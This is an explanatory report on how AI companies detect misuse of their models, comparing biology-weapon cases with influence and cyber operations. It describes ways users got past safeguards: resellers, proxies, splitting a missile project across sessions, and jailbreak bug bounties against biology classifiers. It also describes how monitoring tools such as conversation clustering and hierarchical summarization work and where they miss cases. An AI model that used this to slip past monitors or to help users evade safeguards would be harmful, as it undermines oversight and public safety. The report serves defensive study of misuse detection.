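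How much blocking is worthwhile depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. Suppose a company blocks 10 million harmless requests for every harmful one, and each wrong block costs a user $10 of time. Stopping one harmful request then costs $100 million. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, blocking is worthwhile when the model's answer has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an attack that would not otherwise happen. If each wrong block instead costs $1,000 in delayed research, the chance has to be more than 1 in 100.

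## How can a detector be built and tested without confirmed cases?

To measure how many harmful requests its detector misses, a company needs examples whose purpose it already knows. Exposed influence operations regularly supply them. In biology, Anthropic has published five cases but did not establish a harmful purpose in any of them, so companies have to build and test their detectors with substitutes.

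### Learning from exposed operations

All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from the project led Anthropic to a Claude account that was producing pro-Russian content for the station. The project's reporting also confirmed who was involved, so Anthropic didn't have to rely only on its own reading of the conversations. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detections based on the operator's behaviour.

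Outsiders can check influence operations because propaganda has to appear in public. In one case, Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text Claude had written. Operators also reveal their identities in conversation. The users of three Iranian accounts hid their locations with foreign phone numbers and VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions and roles. Public sources then corroborated the identities of people involved.

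Each exposed influence operation gives Anthropic conversations it can label as propaganda with good reason. It can train a detector on some of them and test the detector on the rest. Operators who come back with new accounts add more examples and reveal which of their habits stay the same. Anthropic also publishes some of the domains and account names it finds, so other companies can search for them and notice mistakes.

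Part of this cycle also works in biology. The operator of the chikungunya platform came back too, and Anthropic says it is using what it learned to improve its safeguards. But Anthropic confirmed only that these users evaded its access controls, not that they were working on weapons. A detector trained on their accounts would get better at finding covert resellers and their customers, many of whom may be ordinary scientists.

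### Substitutes for real cases

The simplest substitute for confirmed cases is a set of rules, written by experts, that describe what is dangerous. These rules can cover an attack that nobody has tried yet, but they depend on the experts' assumptions about what an attacker would need. If the same experts also write the test, a high score shows only that the detector follows their rules.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tried to avoid this circularity when they tested a system that screens plans for editing human genomes. Part of the system uses lists of known cancer genes to judge whether an edit would be in a dangerous place. The researchers tested it on genes that experiments in mice had linked to cancer, leaving out those already named in the system's own source. Given one of the remaining cancer genes and one other gene, the system would rank the cancer gene as more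 dangerous about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The mouse experiments gave Ali and colleagues an answer that didn't depend on their own rules. No similar experiment exists for intent. To find out whether a request came from a weapons programme, someone has to investigate the person who sent it.

Companies can also use synthetic data, which are invented requests and answers that follow the experts' rules. Anthropic generated training data from written rules when it revised the Fable 5 classifier. This method can produce thousands of examples in many styles and languages without waiting for an attacker. The examples can teach a classifier to recognise a dangerous subject, but whoever writes them has to imagine how a weapons scientist would ask. If the requests sound sinister, the classifier may learn to flag sinister wording, which a competent attacker would avoid, but if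 they sound like ordinary research, they may be indistinguishable from the harmless examples, and the classifier can't learn to separate the two.

In red-team exercises, real people play the part of attackers. Anthropic had Deloitte consultants with biosecurity experience question its models for three days. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a biological weapon but still made critical errors. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but can't by itself show that a model systematically helps non-experts as a group. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

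A bug bounty opens the exercise to many more people and pays them for finding weaknesses. Anthropic gives approved hackers eight harmful biology questions that its classifiers would normally block, and pays up to $45,000 for a new technique that gets useful answers across all eight. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 hackers have taken part each month. Anthropic can train its classifiers on their attempts, and usually runs a separate bounty before a major change.

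A successful attack proves that there is a weakness. Failed attempts are informative too, because a technique that 100 motivated hackers can't find is probably out of reach for most novices. But everyone in the bounty starts with a forbidden question and tries to get it answered, so the exercise doesn't test whether the company would notice someone who asks only permitted questions. The scientists in Anthropic's two toxin cases got most of their help without having to defeat the classifier.

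Anthropic also pays specialist firms to search the dark web for ways around its safeguards that are relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and for markets that sell these techniques or stolen access keys. This gives it some evidence about real people. But the sale alone isn't evidence of a particular motive, because someone could buy access to an unrestricted model for many reasons.

### How little a perfect score proves

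Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 100 harmless requests. If its true false-positive rate were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing this well (0.97^100). At 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. For n independent harmless requests and no false alarms, the limit is:

highest plausible false-positive rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3 divided by n.

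The same reasoning gives a lower limit on recall when a detector catches every one of n known cases:

lowest plausible recall = 0.05^(1/n)

A detector with a recall of 55% would catch five cases out of five about 5% of the time, so five successes support a recall of only about 55% or more. The limit rises slowly with more cases:

| Known cases, all caught | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
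| 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

Harmless examples are much easier to find than harmful ones. In the earlier example with 100 million accounts, the company needed a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100 million for half its weapons alarms to be correct. To show that the rate was that low, it would have to check about 33 million harmless accounts without a false alarm. A large company could run its detector on that many randomly chosen accounts. But with ten weapons accounts in every 100 million, the sample would include about three real cases, so the company would have to investigate each alarm to see whether it was false. Three cases would also be far too few to measure recall.

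These formulas also assume that the examples are independent. Ali and colleagues ran 288 legitimate plans through their system, which refused none of them, but they had made the plans from only three templates. The highest plausible rate of wrongful refusals is about 1% if all 288 plans count as independent, but 63% if only the three templates do.

Synthetic data can create the same false confidence. Suppose a classifier blocks 10,000 rewordings of eight harmful questions. If rewording makes no difference to the classifier, the company has in effect tested it on eight examples, which is only enough to show that recall is at least about 69%. Even that figure would apply to attackers only if the eight questions were a random sample of what attackers ask.

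Known cases aren't a random sample of all cases. If a company tested a detector on five cases the detector itself had found, it would measure a recall of 100%, no matter how many other cases the detector had missed. Cases from outside tips make a better test, though they may also be easier to find than most.

### Why logs don't show uplift

Even if a company had a confirmed case and a complete record of the conversations, it wouldn't know how much its model had helped. Uplift is the difference between what the user could do with the model and what they could have done without it. The logs show what the user did with the model, but not whether they could have got the same help from a textbook, a search engine or a colleague.

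In the avian influenza case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical, based on the exchanges and the limited abilities of the two models involved. It also estimated that a more capable Claude model would have provided substantially more uplift. This is a reasonable way to judge how useful the answers were, but it doesn't show how the researcher would have managed without Claude.

Anthropic reported that in its planning trial, people using Sonnet 4, one of these models, scored an average of 42%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. But the trial tested how well novices could plan to acquire a weapon. A working influenza researcher would already know much of what a novice had to learn, and might benefit more from faster data analysis, which the trial didn't measure.

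### What trials with novices found

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison by giving similar groups different tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

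Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

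Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

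The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and newer models may help more. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design but had no authority over it.

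The results were very different for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

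AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But that interval is for an odds ratio, so the 4.16 seems to compare odds, not accuracy. The benefit is still large. On three of the four problem sets with expert results, novices with AI outperformed the experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

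The study has several weaknesses. Much of it rests on ten people, some participants had experience evaluating AI models, a few found test questions online, and the choice of models changed during the study. Almost 90% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. In one way this is a more realistic test than a bug bounty, because they were trying to solve a problem, not break the system. But a company might be willing to answer many of the questions they asked.

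*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also describes two earlier planning studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Hong's and Zhang's contrasting results fit the review's suggestion, though their studies also differed in their participants and in how they measured success.

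More recent trials have again tested planning. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used an unreleased AI model from the start, a second used only public tools, and a third made a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons.

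The 139 people who worked on biological weapons may still have got some help, because an improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, and nobody carried out the plans.

Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection ran a trial comparing how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Beam and with Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference and concludes that neither model offers material uplift. The trial only weakly supports that conclusion because it was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either adds to what a novice could do without AI. Reflection says it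 is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Trials also tend to lag behind the models people use. Anthropic didn't repeat its planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need its stricter safeguards. The strongest models get those safeguards without a trial, which is cautious but leaves their uplift unmeasured.

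### Judging a single transcript

Although a trial can't tell a company how much a particular user benefited, it can show which clues in a transcript are misleading.

The amount of use is one such clue. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users of the models were more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. The thousands of messages in the influenza case are therefore weak evidence of uplift. A user's confidence is also a poor guide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI averaged only about 45% on answers they said they were completely sure of.

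A transcript also doesn't show what other sources the user has. On one of the eight problem sets, novices scored about 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had received the scientific paper explaining the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why AI didn't help, though they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. A user who already had the right paper could ask a model the same questions as someone who didn't, and gain much less from the answers.

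Corrected mistakes may be a better clue. Zhang and colleagues found that responses written with AI contained more corrections of major errors, and they suggest that these corrections may account for the benefit better than the models' explanations do. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and they used AI models to count the corrections. A reviewer could still look for serious errors that the model caught, but the transcript wouldn't show whether the user would have noticed them anyway when the experiment failed.

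## Does the contrast hold for every influence operation and every biology case?

The contrast doesn't hold in several published cases. Most of the influence operations described so far were large and repetitive, while most of the biology projects left little material and could have been innocent. But some influence operations involved a few people doing what looked like ordinary editing, and one biologist may have exchanged more messages with Claude than some propagandists did.

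### Influence operations that looked like editing

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users did editorial work for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and an employee of a state-owned outlet had Claude write captions, short headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

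Any newsroom might ask for the same help. Much of the deception lay in how the articles circulated afterwards. Several outlets repeated the former editor's stories so that the stories seemed independently confirmed, and some of the contractor's work went to a supposedly independent Telegram channel.

Anthropic's internal detections picked up the four accounts, so an operation doesn't need hundreds of accounts to be detected. Investigators then compared Claude's output with what the outlets had published and found only a few matches, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and some text that went on air. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude, but even one exact match with a state outlet's post is hard to explain as coincidence.

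The three Iranian accounts produced a lot of office paperwork, such as operating manuals, project plans and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Much of this could have come from any government department, but the users described their work as "cognitive warfare", and one wrote that a cultural attaché's role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". They also named their own institutions, so their purpose was unusually clear.

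Three accounts on Claude can also be a small part of a much larger operation. One of the Iranian institutions worked with dozens of activists and paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels.

A separate Iranian operation used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to real news outlets. According to CNA, about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, under seven invented bylines. That is about one article a month for each byline, a pace a freelance journalist could keep up. In at least one case, a platform's transparency settings showed that a supposedly Western journalist's social media accounts were based in Iran. OpenAI also lists mass commenting among the operation's activities, so some of its work was on a larger scale.

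Small operations may have more influence than large ones. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns to place false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. Anthropic also found that genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the content. A company that looked only for bulk production could therefore miss some of the most effective propaganda.

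### Biology projects with plenty of text

The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. By comparison, the Bangladeshi operator could have used about 100 batch requests to produce all the fake news that Anthropic counted.

The reseller relay behind the orthopoxvirus application was even busier, with tens of thousands of messages within days. But most of them came from other customers, so an investigator can learn almost nothing about the scientist from the account's message count.

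The items in a large influence operation resemble each other, but a scientist's messages change as the project moves from planning to analysis and writing. Reading more of these messages can reveal a great deal about the research. But an honest influenza researcher would also send thousands of messages about such a project, so the number of messages isn't evidence of a harmful purpose.

Biology cases can therefore have plenty of text, but investigators lack a large number of known offenders and clear evidence of what those offenders intended.

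The content isn't always ambiguous either. Some ChatGPT users asked outright about poisons and biological weapons. Harmful work is hard to tell apart from legitimate research mainly when the user has scientific training.

### Conventional weapons

Like the biology cases, work on conventional weapons can involve a few skilled people and technology with civilian uses. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a small number of highly trained people could do.

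One group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop software that steers and stabilises missiles. Part of the work was adapting an open-source autopilot of a kind that also flies civilian drones. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

The purpose was clear once investigators looked at the sessions together. One of the group's projects was a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group also test-fired a guided rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic describes nothing comparable in its biology cases, where it couldn't establish whether some of the planned experiments took place.

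Investigators also had less to prove, because Anthropic's rules prohibit developing a weapon such as a missile for any reason, while studying a virus can be allowed.

Other weapons developers revealed their purpose through the targets they chose. A user in China was building software to plan attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan partway through the project. A group of freelancers in Russia trained drone software to sort what it saw into "enemy" and "friendly". The freelancers used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary work, so account linking would have connected all nine without showing which one contained the weapons project.

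In the hardest of these cases to recognise, a buyer who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and write tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. One order was for magnetic sensors, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

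However, the buyer also used Claude to write briefings for a director, and these openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The briefings showed that the buyer was evading the controls, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that every final customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry.

Internal reports also exposed the Russian operation that ran the Social Research Center. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators were using AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught".

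One of the toxin researchers also wrote progress reports with Claude, but Anthropic didn't find a harmful purpose in them. Such paperwork reveals a hidden aim only if the writer knows the aim and has a reason to mention it. Getting around trade controls was the buyer's job, so a useful briefing had to cover it. A scientist in a programme like Biopreparat might not know the programme's aim.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

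Cyber misuse is common enough to study statistically. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with three components:

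| Component | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and how the user accessed it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

The number of techniques a person used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was also a weak guide, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score.

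What people were doing mattered more. The best single marker of high risk was lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in. The 54 users who had help with this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Other techniques, such as hiding malicious code, were so common that they did little to distinguish high-risk users from the rest.

The account behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored 100. It used 30 techniques, but several low-risk users had used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the attackers' use of Claude to carry out many stages of the operation with little human direction. They conclude that the most dangerous users often look ordinary if investigators consider only the type and number of techniques.

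These estimates are fairly precise because they draw on so many cases. If the 832 accounts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.27 would run from about 0.21 to 0.33. With only five cases, the interval would run from about −0.80 to 0.93, so investigators couldn't tell whether the true relationship was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent.

The accounts weren't a random sample, though, because the researchers chose ones with enough information to identify their techniques. The scores also depend partly on judgments about which activities are harmful, and Claude itself graded the users' technical skill. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

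A more basic limitation for comparison with biology is that the study included only accounts Anthropic had already banned. The results can help investigators decide which attackers are most dangerous, but they don't show how to distinguish an attacker from a security professional who tests networks with permission. That would have required a comparison group of legitimate users who did similar work. Biology investigators also have to distinguish malicious users from legitimate ones, and they have far fewer cases.

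### Volume against ambiguity

The table below sorts cases by how much material the users produced and whether Anthropic could establish a prohibited purpose. The rows are approximate because Anthropic doesn't give message counts for every case. The lower row includes cases without a large reported count. The orthopoxvirus project is in that row because its author used the busy account for only about an hour.

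| | Prohibited purpose established | Purpose unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Large volume | French agency's news sites, Bangladeshi fake news, dating apps | Avian influenza research |
| Small or unreported volume | Russian state media, Iranian institutions, Yemeni missile software, Russian buyer | Chikungunya, orthopoxvirus and both toxin projects |

Ambiguity seems to matter more than volume. Anthropic could establish the purpose of small influence operations, but thousands of messages weren't enough to settle the influenza case. Volume may still help a company notice an operation.

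Ambiguous requests are less of a problem when other evidence shows their purpose, as the studio's advertising did in the dating app case and the briefings did in the Russian buyer case. Anthropic found no comparable evidence in its biology cases.

The split between the two fields looks very strong at first. Anthropic established deception in all nine of its influence cases and a harmful purpose in none of its five biology cases. If chance decided which nine of the 14 cases had a clear purpose, all nine would be influence operations only once in 2,002 times.

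But that calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't choose the cases for their clarity or ambiguity. Anthropic selected the biology cases partly to illustrate difficult judgments, so we should expect them to be ambiguous. It also says that the cases throughout its report are notable and novel, not typical.

The influence cases may mislead in the opposite way. Anthropic has to find evidence of deception before it can call a case an influence operation. Suppose someone used Claude to write a few political articles and investigators couldn't discover who was behind them. The account might belong to a covert propagandist or a sincere columnist, and Anthropic would have little reason to publish the case. The nine published operations therefore can't show how often investigators fail to reach a conclusion.

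A fairer comparison would cover every investigation Anthropic opened in both fields, including those it abandoned. If investigators failed to establish the purpose in 20% of suspected influence cases and 90% of suspected biology cases, that would be much better evidence that biology is more ambiguous. Anthropic hasn't published such figures.

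## Which methods and skills carry over?

Methods that show who is using an account and how they got access work in biology much as they do elsewhere, but methods that depend on large numbers of accounts or on public content work less well. None of these methods reliably shows what a scientist intends to do with the results.

### Account linking and broken access rules

In the orthopoxvirus case, someone created the account with a random email address shortly before using it, and accessed it through US servers that hid its real location. Anthropic traced the logins to proxies, which are computers that pass on other people's traffic. A banned account farm, an operation that creates accounts in bulk, had used the same proxies.

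The avian influenza researcher also connected through a US server and used an email address with an automatically generated username. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. Institutional ties weren't violations in themselves, but they helped Anthropic decide what to examine, as in the chikungunya case.

Linked accounts can mean less in biology than in an influence operation, where they usually belong to the same operator. Scientists who use a reseller may be linked only by their shared supplier. Anthropic saw this kind of link when it investigated Chinese AI developers that were using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. Alibaba reached Claude through two large pools of fake accounts, one with nearly 5,000 accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from its competitors DeepSeek and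 Xiaomi. A weapons scientist and a student could share accounts in the same way.

Some users may not know that they are breaking Anthropic's rules. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fake accounts. A scientist who thought they were using Kimi could therefore appear in Anthropic's records as someone hiding their location. Anthropic doesn't report that this happened in any of its biology cases, and it believes the avian influenza researcher knew they had to stay hidden.

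The more serious limit is that a lawful user with a real affiliation breaks no access rules. If four of the ten weapons accounts in the earlier example belonged to such users, even a perfect system for finding rule-breakers would miss all four.

Blocking users by country is also imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum points out that users can get around location checks with VPNs and that sanctions lists often don't match the actual threats. A company that relies on such lists will exclude many harmless scientists and admit some dangerous ones.

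Account data can still help if a criminal takes over a legitimate scientist's account, because the login details or the kind of work might suddenly change, as with any stolen account. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But a scientist who misuses their own account might show no sudden change in login details or work.

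### Reading a whole history

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request alone.

A Russian-speaking malware developer used several ChatGPT accounts to work on code, much of which also had legitimate uses. The developer returned to the same code across several conversations, which suggested a continuing project. The group behind the accounts also posted evidence of its activities in a Telegram channel for criminals, so OpenAI didn't have to infer the purpose from the code alone.

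Sometimes one account's full history isn't enough to reveal misuse, and investigators have to compare accounts. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that each worked on a single task, such as setting up a private network or adapting a browser extension. An investigator who read only one account might have taken its user for an ordinary software developer. But many of the accounts were active in the same narrow time windows, and their activity overlapped with a hacking campaign that the security company Trellix had described.

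Reading across conversations helped in biology too. After the first bans, Claude edited chikungunya documents that described the changes to the virus differently from the original application. Anthropic's investigators had seen the application, so they could recognise the later work as part of the same research. Scientists often describe a project differently to different readers, so the new wording doesn't prove bad intent.

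The skill of checking whether a user's story fits their activity carries over only partly. A fraud investigator can notice that a user's stated employer doesn't match their location, but needs a biologist's help to judge whether an experiment makes sense for a stated medical purpose. Even a biologist may find that the user's whole history is consistent with both vaccine research and weapons research.

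### Summarising one user's history

A company with millions of users can't have people read every user's history. Anthropic developed a tool for this problem when it launched a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A thousand clicks might reveal a lot about the user's purpose that a single click doesn't.

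Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how the tool works:

1. **Summarise each interaction.** A language model condenses a request and its answer into a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The original can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The summary includes the user's apparent intent and any effects outside the conversation.
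2. **Summarise the summaries.** A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites specific interactions as evidence.
3. **Rate the harm.** The model assigns the activity to a harm category, which determines whether a person should look at it.
4. **Check the evidence.** A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

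The method doesn't depend on finding many similar users, so it suits a search for one person working on a long project. It can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions didn't specifically cover.

When Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. At that rate, a history of 50 interactions would contain about two summaries that weren't accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole histories highly reliable in practice, but say their quality is harder to measure. Reviewers looked at the original conversations only when a report suggested a violation, which works well for finding false alarms but poorly for finding harmful users whose reports looked innocent.

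These results come from computer use, where the worst behaviour Anthropic found among real users was advertising spam. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to help experts review how people used Claude. Biology may be harder to summarise, because the detail that makes an experiment dangerous might be a single line in a long protocol, and a model that reduces 200,000 tokens to 400 could omit it.

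### Clustering many users' conversations

Anthropic's other main tool, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), starts with many users at once. It sorts conversations into groups without anyone having to read them. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. The system then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm clusters conversations with similar embeddings. Finally, a model titles each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader categories.

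Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it can analyse 100,000 conversations for about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

To protect privacy, Clio normally discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. The avian influenza researcher sent thousands of messages, but Clio would discard a cluster containing only those messages because they all came from one account. If the messages were part of a larger cluster of influenza research, its title would describe what most of the group was doing.

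Anthropic lifts these minimums when it uses Clio for safety work, so small clusters can remain visible. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results back to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. The clustering may also handle rare topics badly. They add that Clio can't definitively determine what a user intends.

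Clio works well against coordinated abuse. It found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but further investigation showed the accounts were working together to produce spam. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude, which could help in detecting bioweapon uplift because several of the scientists used resellers.

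Clio can also help a company improve its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each cluster with how concerning another model rated it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements helped identify classifier errors. For example, the classifiers wrongly flagged discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The same comparison could reveal that a biology classifier was blocking a common type of coursework question, but it would be less useful for finding a single dangerous user the classifier had missed.

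### Tips and sharing between companies

Outside evidence has helped AI companies find hackers and propagandists and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI connected a group of Chinese-language accounts to known hackers partly because one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI also rated "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that seemed to have partnerships with British websites, as Category Three on the Breakout Scale. It decided that this rating was too high after VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

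A secret weapons project leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find than an influence operation does. Colleagues, suppliers or intelligence agencies might still notice something, but Anthropic doesn't mention an outside tip in any of its five biology cases.

AI companies can also learn from each other. After Anthropic described an influence operation in March 2025, OpenAI linked it to "A2Z", an operation it had disrupted the year before. Sharing may be even more useful when a user switches between models, as the chikungunya platform did automatically, because each company sees only the requests that reach its own model.

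A formal channel for such exchanges already exists. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* says this includes information about biological threats. The published material doesn't show how often companies have used the channel to identify a suspected weapons scientist.

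The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting. A single mechanism for both could be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. In biology, for example, a company could share a suspicious network address with another company after a brief investigation, but it would need much better evidence before telling a government that a named scientist might be building a weapon.

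Sharing lists of suspects between companies can do more harm in biology than in work on influence operations, because an innocent virologist on the list might lose access to every major model.

Two companies' suspicions may also rest on the same evidence. Suppose both flag the same scientist because of one proxy with a likelihood ratio of 20. If they treat the flags as independent, they will multiply the ratios and get 400, but the combined ratio is still 20 because both flags reflect the same fact.

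### Breaking an operation into stages

Investigators of online abuse often use a "kill chain", which divides an operation into stages, to find the earliest point where they can stop it. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes one with ten stages for everything from espionage to scams. The influence operation examples below come from that paper, and the biology examples come from Anthropic's cases.

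| Stage | Influence operation | Nearest equivalent in the biology cases |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Registering websites | Getting accounts through resellers |
| Disguising assets | Stealing profile pictures | Registering accounts under new identities |
| Gathering information | Monitoring popular topics | Reviewing scientific literature |
| Coordinating and planning | Listing targets and hashtags | Designing studies |
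| Testing defences | Checking which posts a platform removes | Testing how a reseller platform handles refused requests |
| Evading detection | Changing network addresses | Hiding a location |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Posting without trying to reach an audience | None |
| Targeted engagement | Sending articles to news outlets | None |
| Compromising assets | Taking over other people's accounts | None described |
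| Enabling longevity | Replacing banned accounts | Regaining access after a ban |

Five of the ten stages carry over fairly directly, because anyone who wants to use an online service covertly has to get accounts, hide and survive bans. Nimmo and Hutchins describe how investigators might notice that an operation always combines an unusual email provider with a certain kind of artificial profile picture, and then find its new accounts before they post anything. An AI company could similarly look for accounts that combine random email addresses with known proxies, and find one before its user asks about biology. If that account came from a reseller, though, the search would also find the reseller's other customers.

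Gathering information and planning also have equivalents, but both are ordinary parts of science, so they give little reason for suspicion. The two engagement stages have no equivalent, because a weapons project doesn't need an audience. The kill chain has no stage for laboratory work.

Nimmo and Hutchins limited their model to behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and left out strategic goals. They also designed it mainly for operations that target people. These choices make sense for propaganda, where the observable behaviour includes the deception itself, but in biology the actor's goals are the main thing an investigator wants to know.

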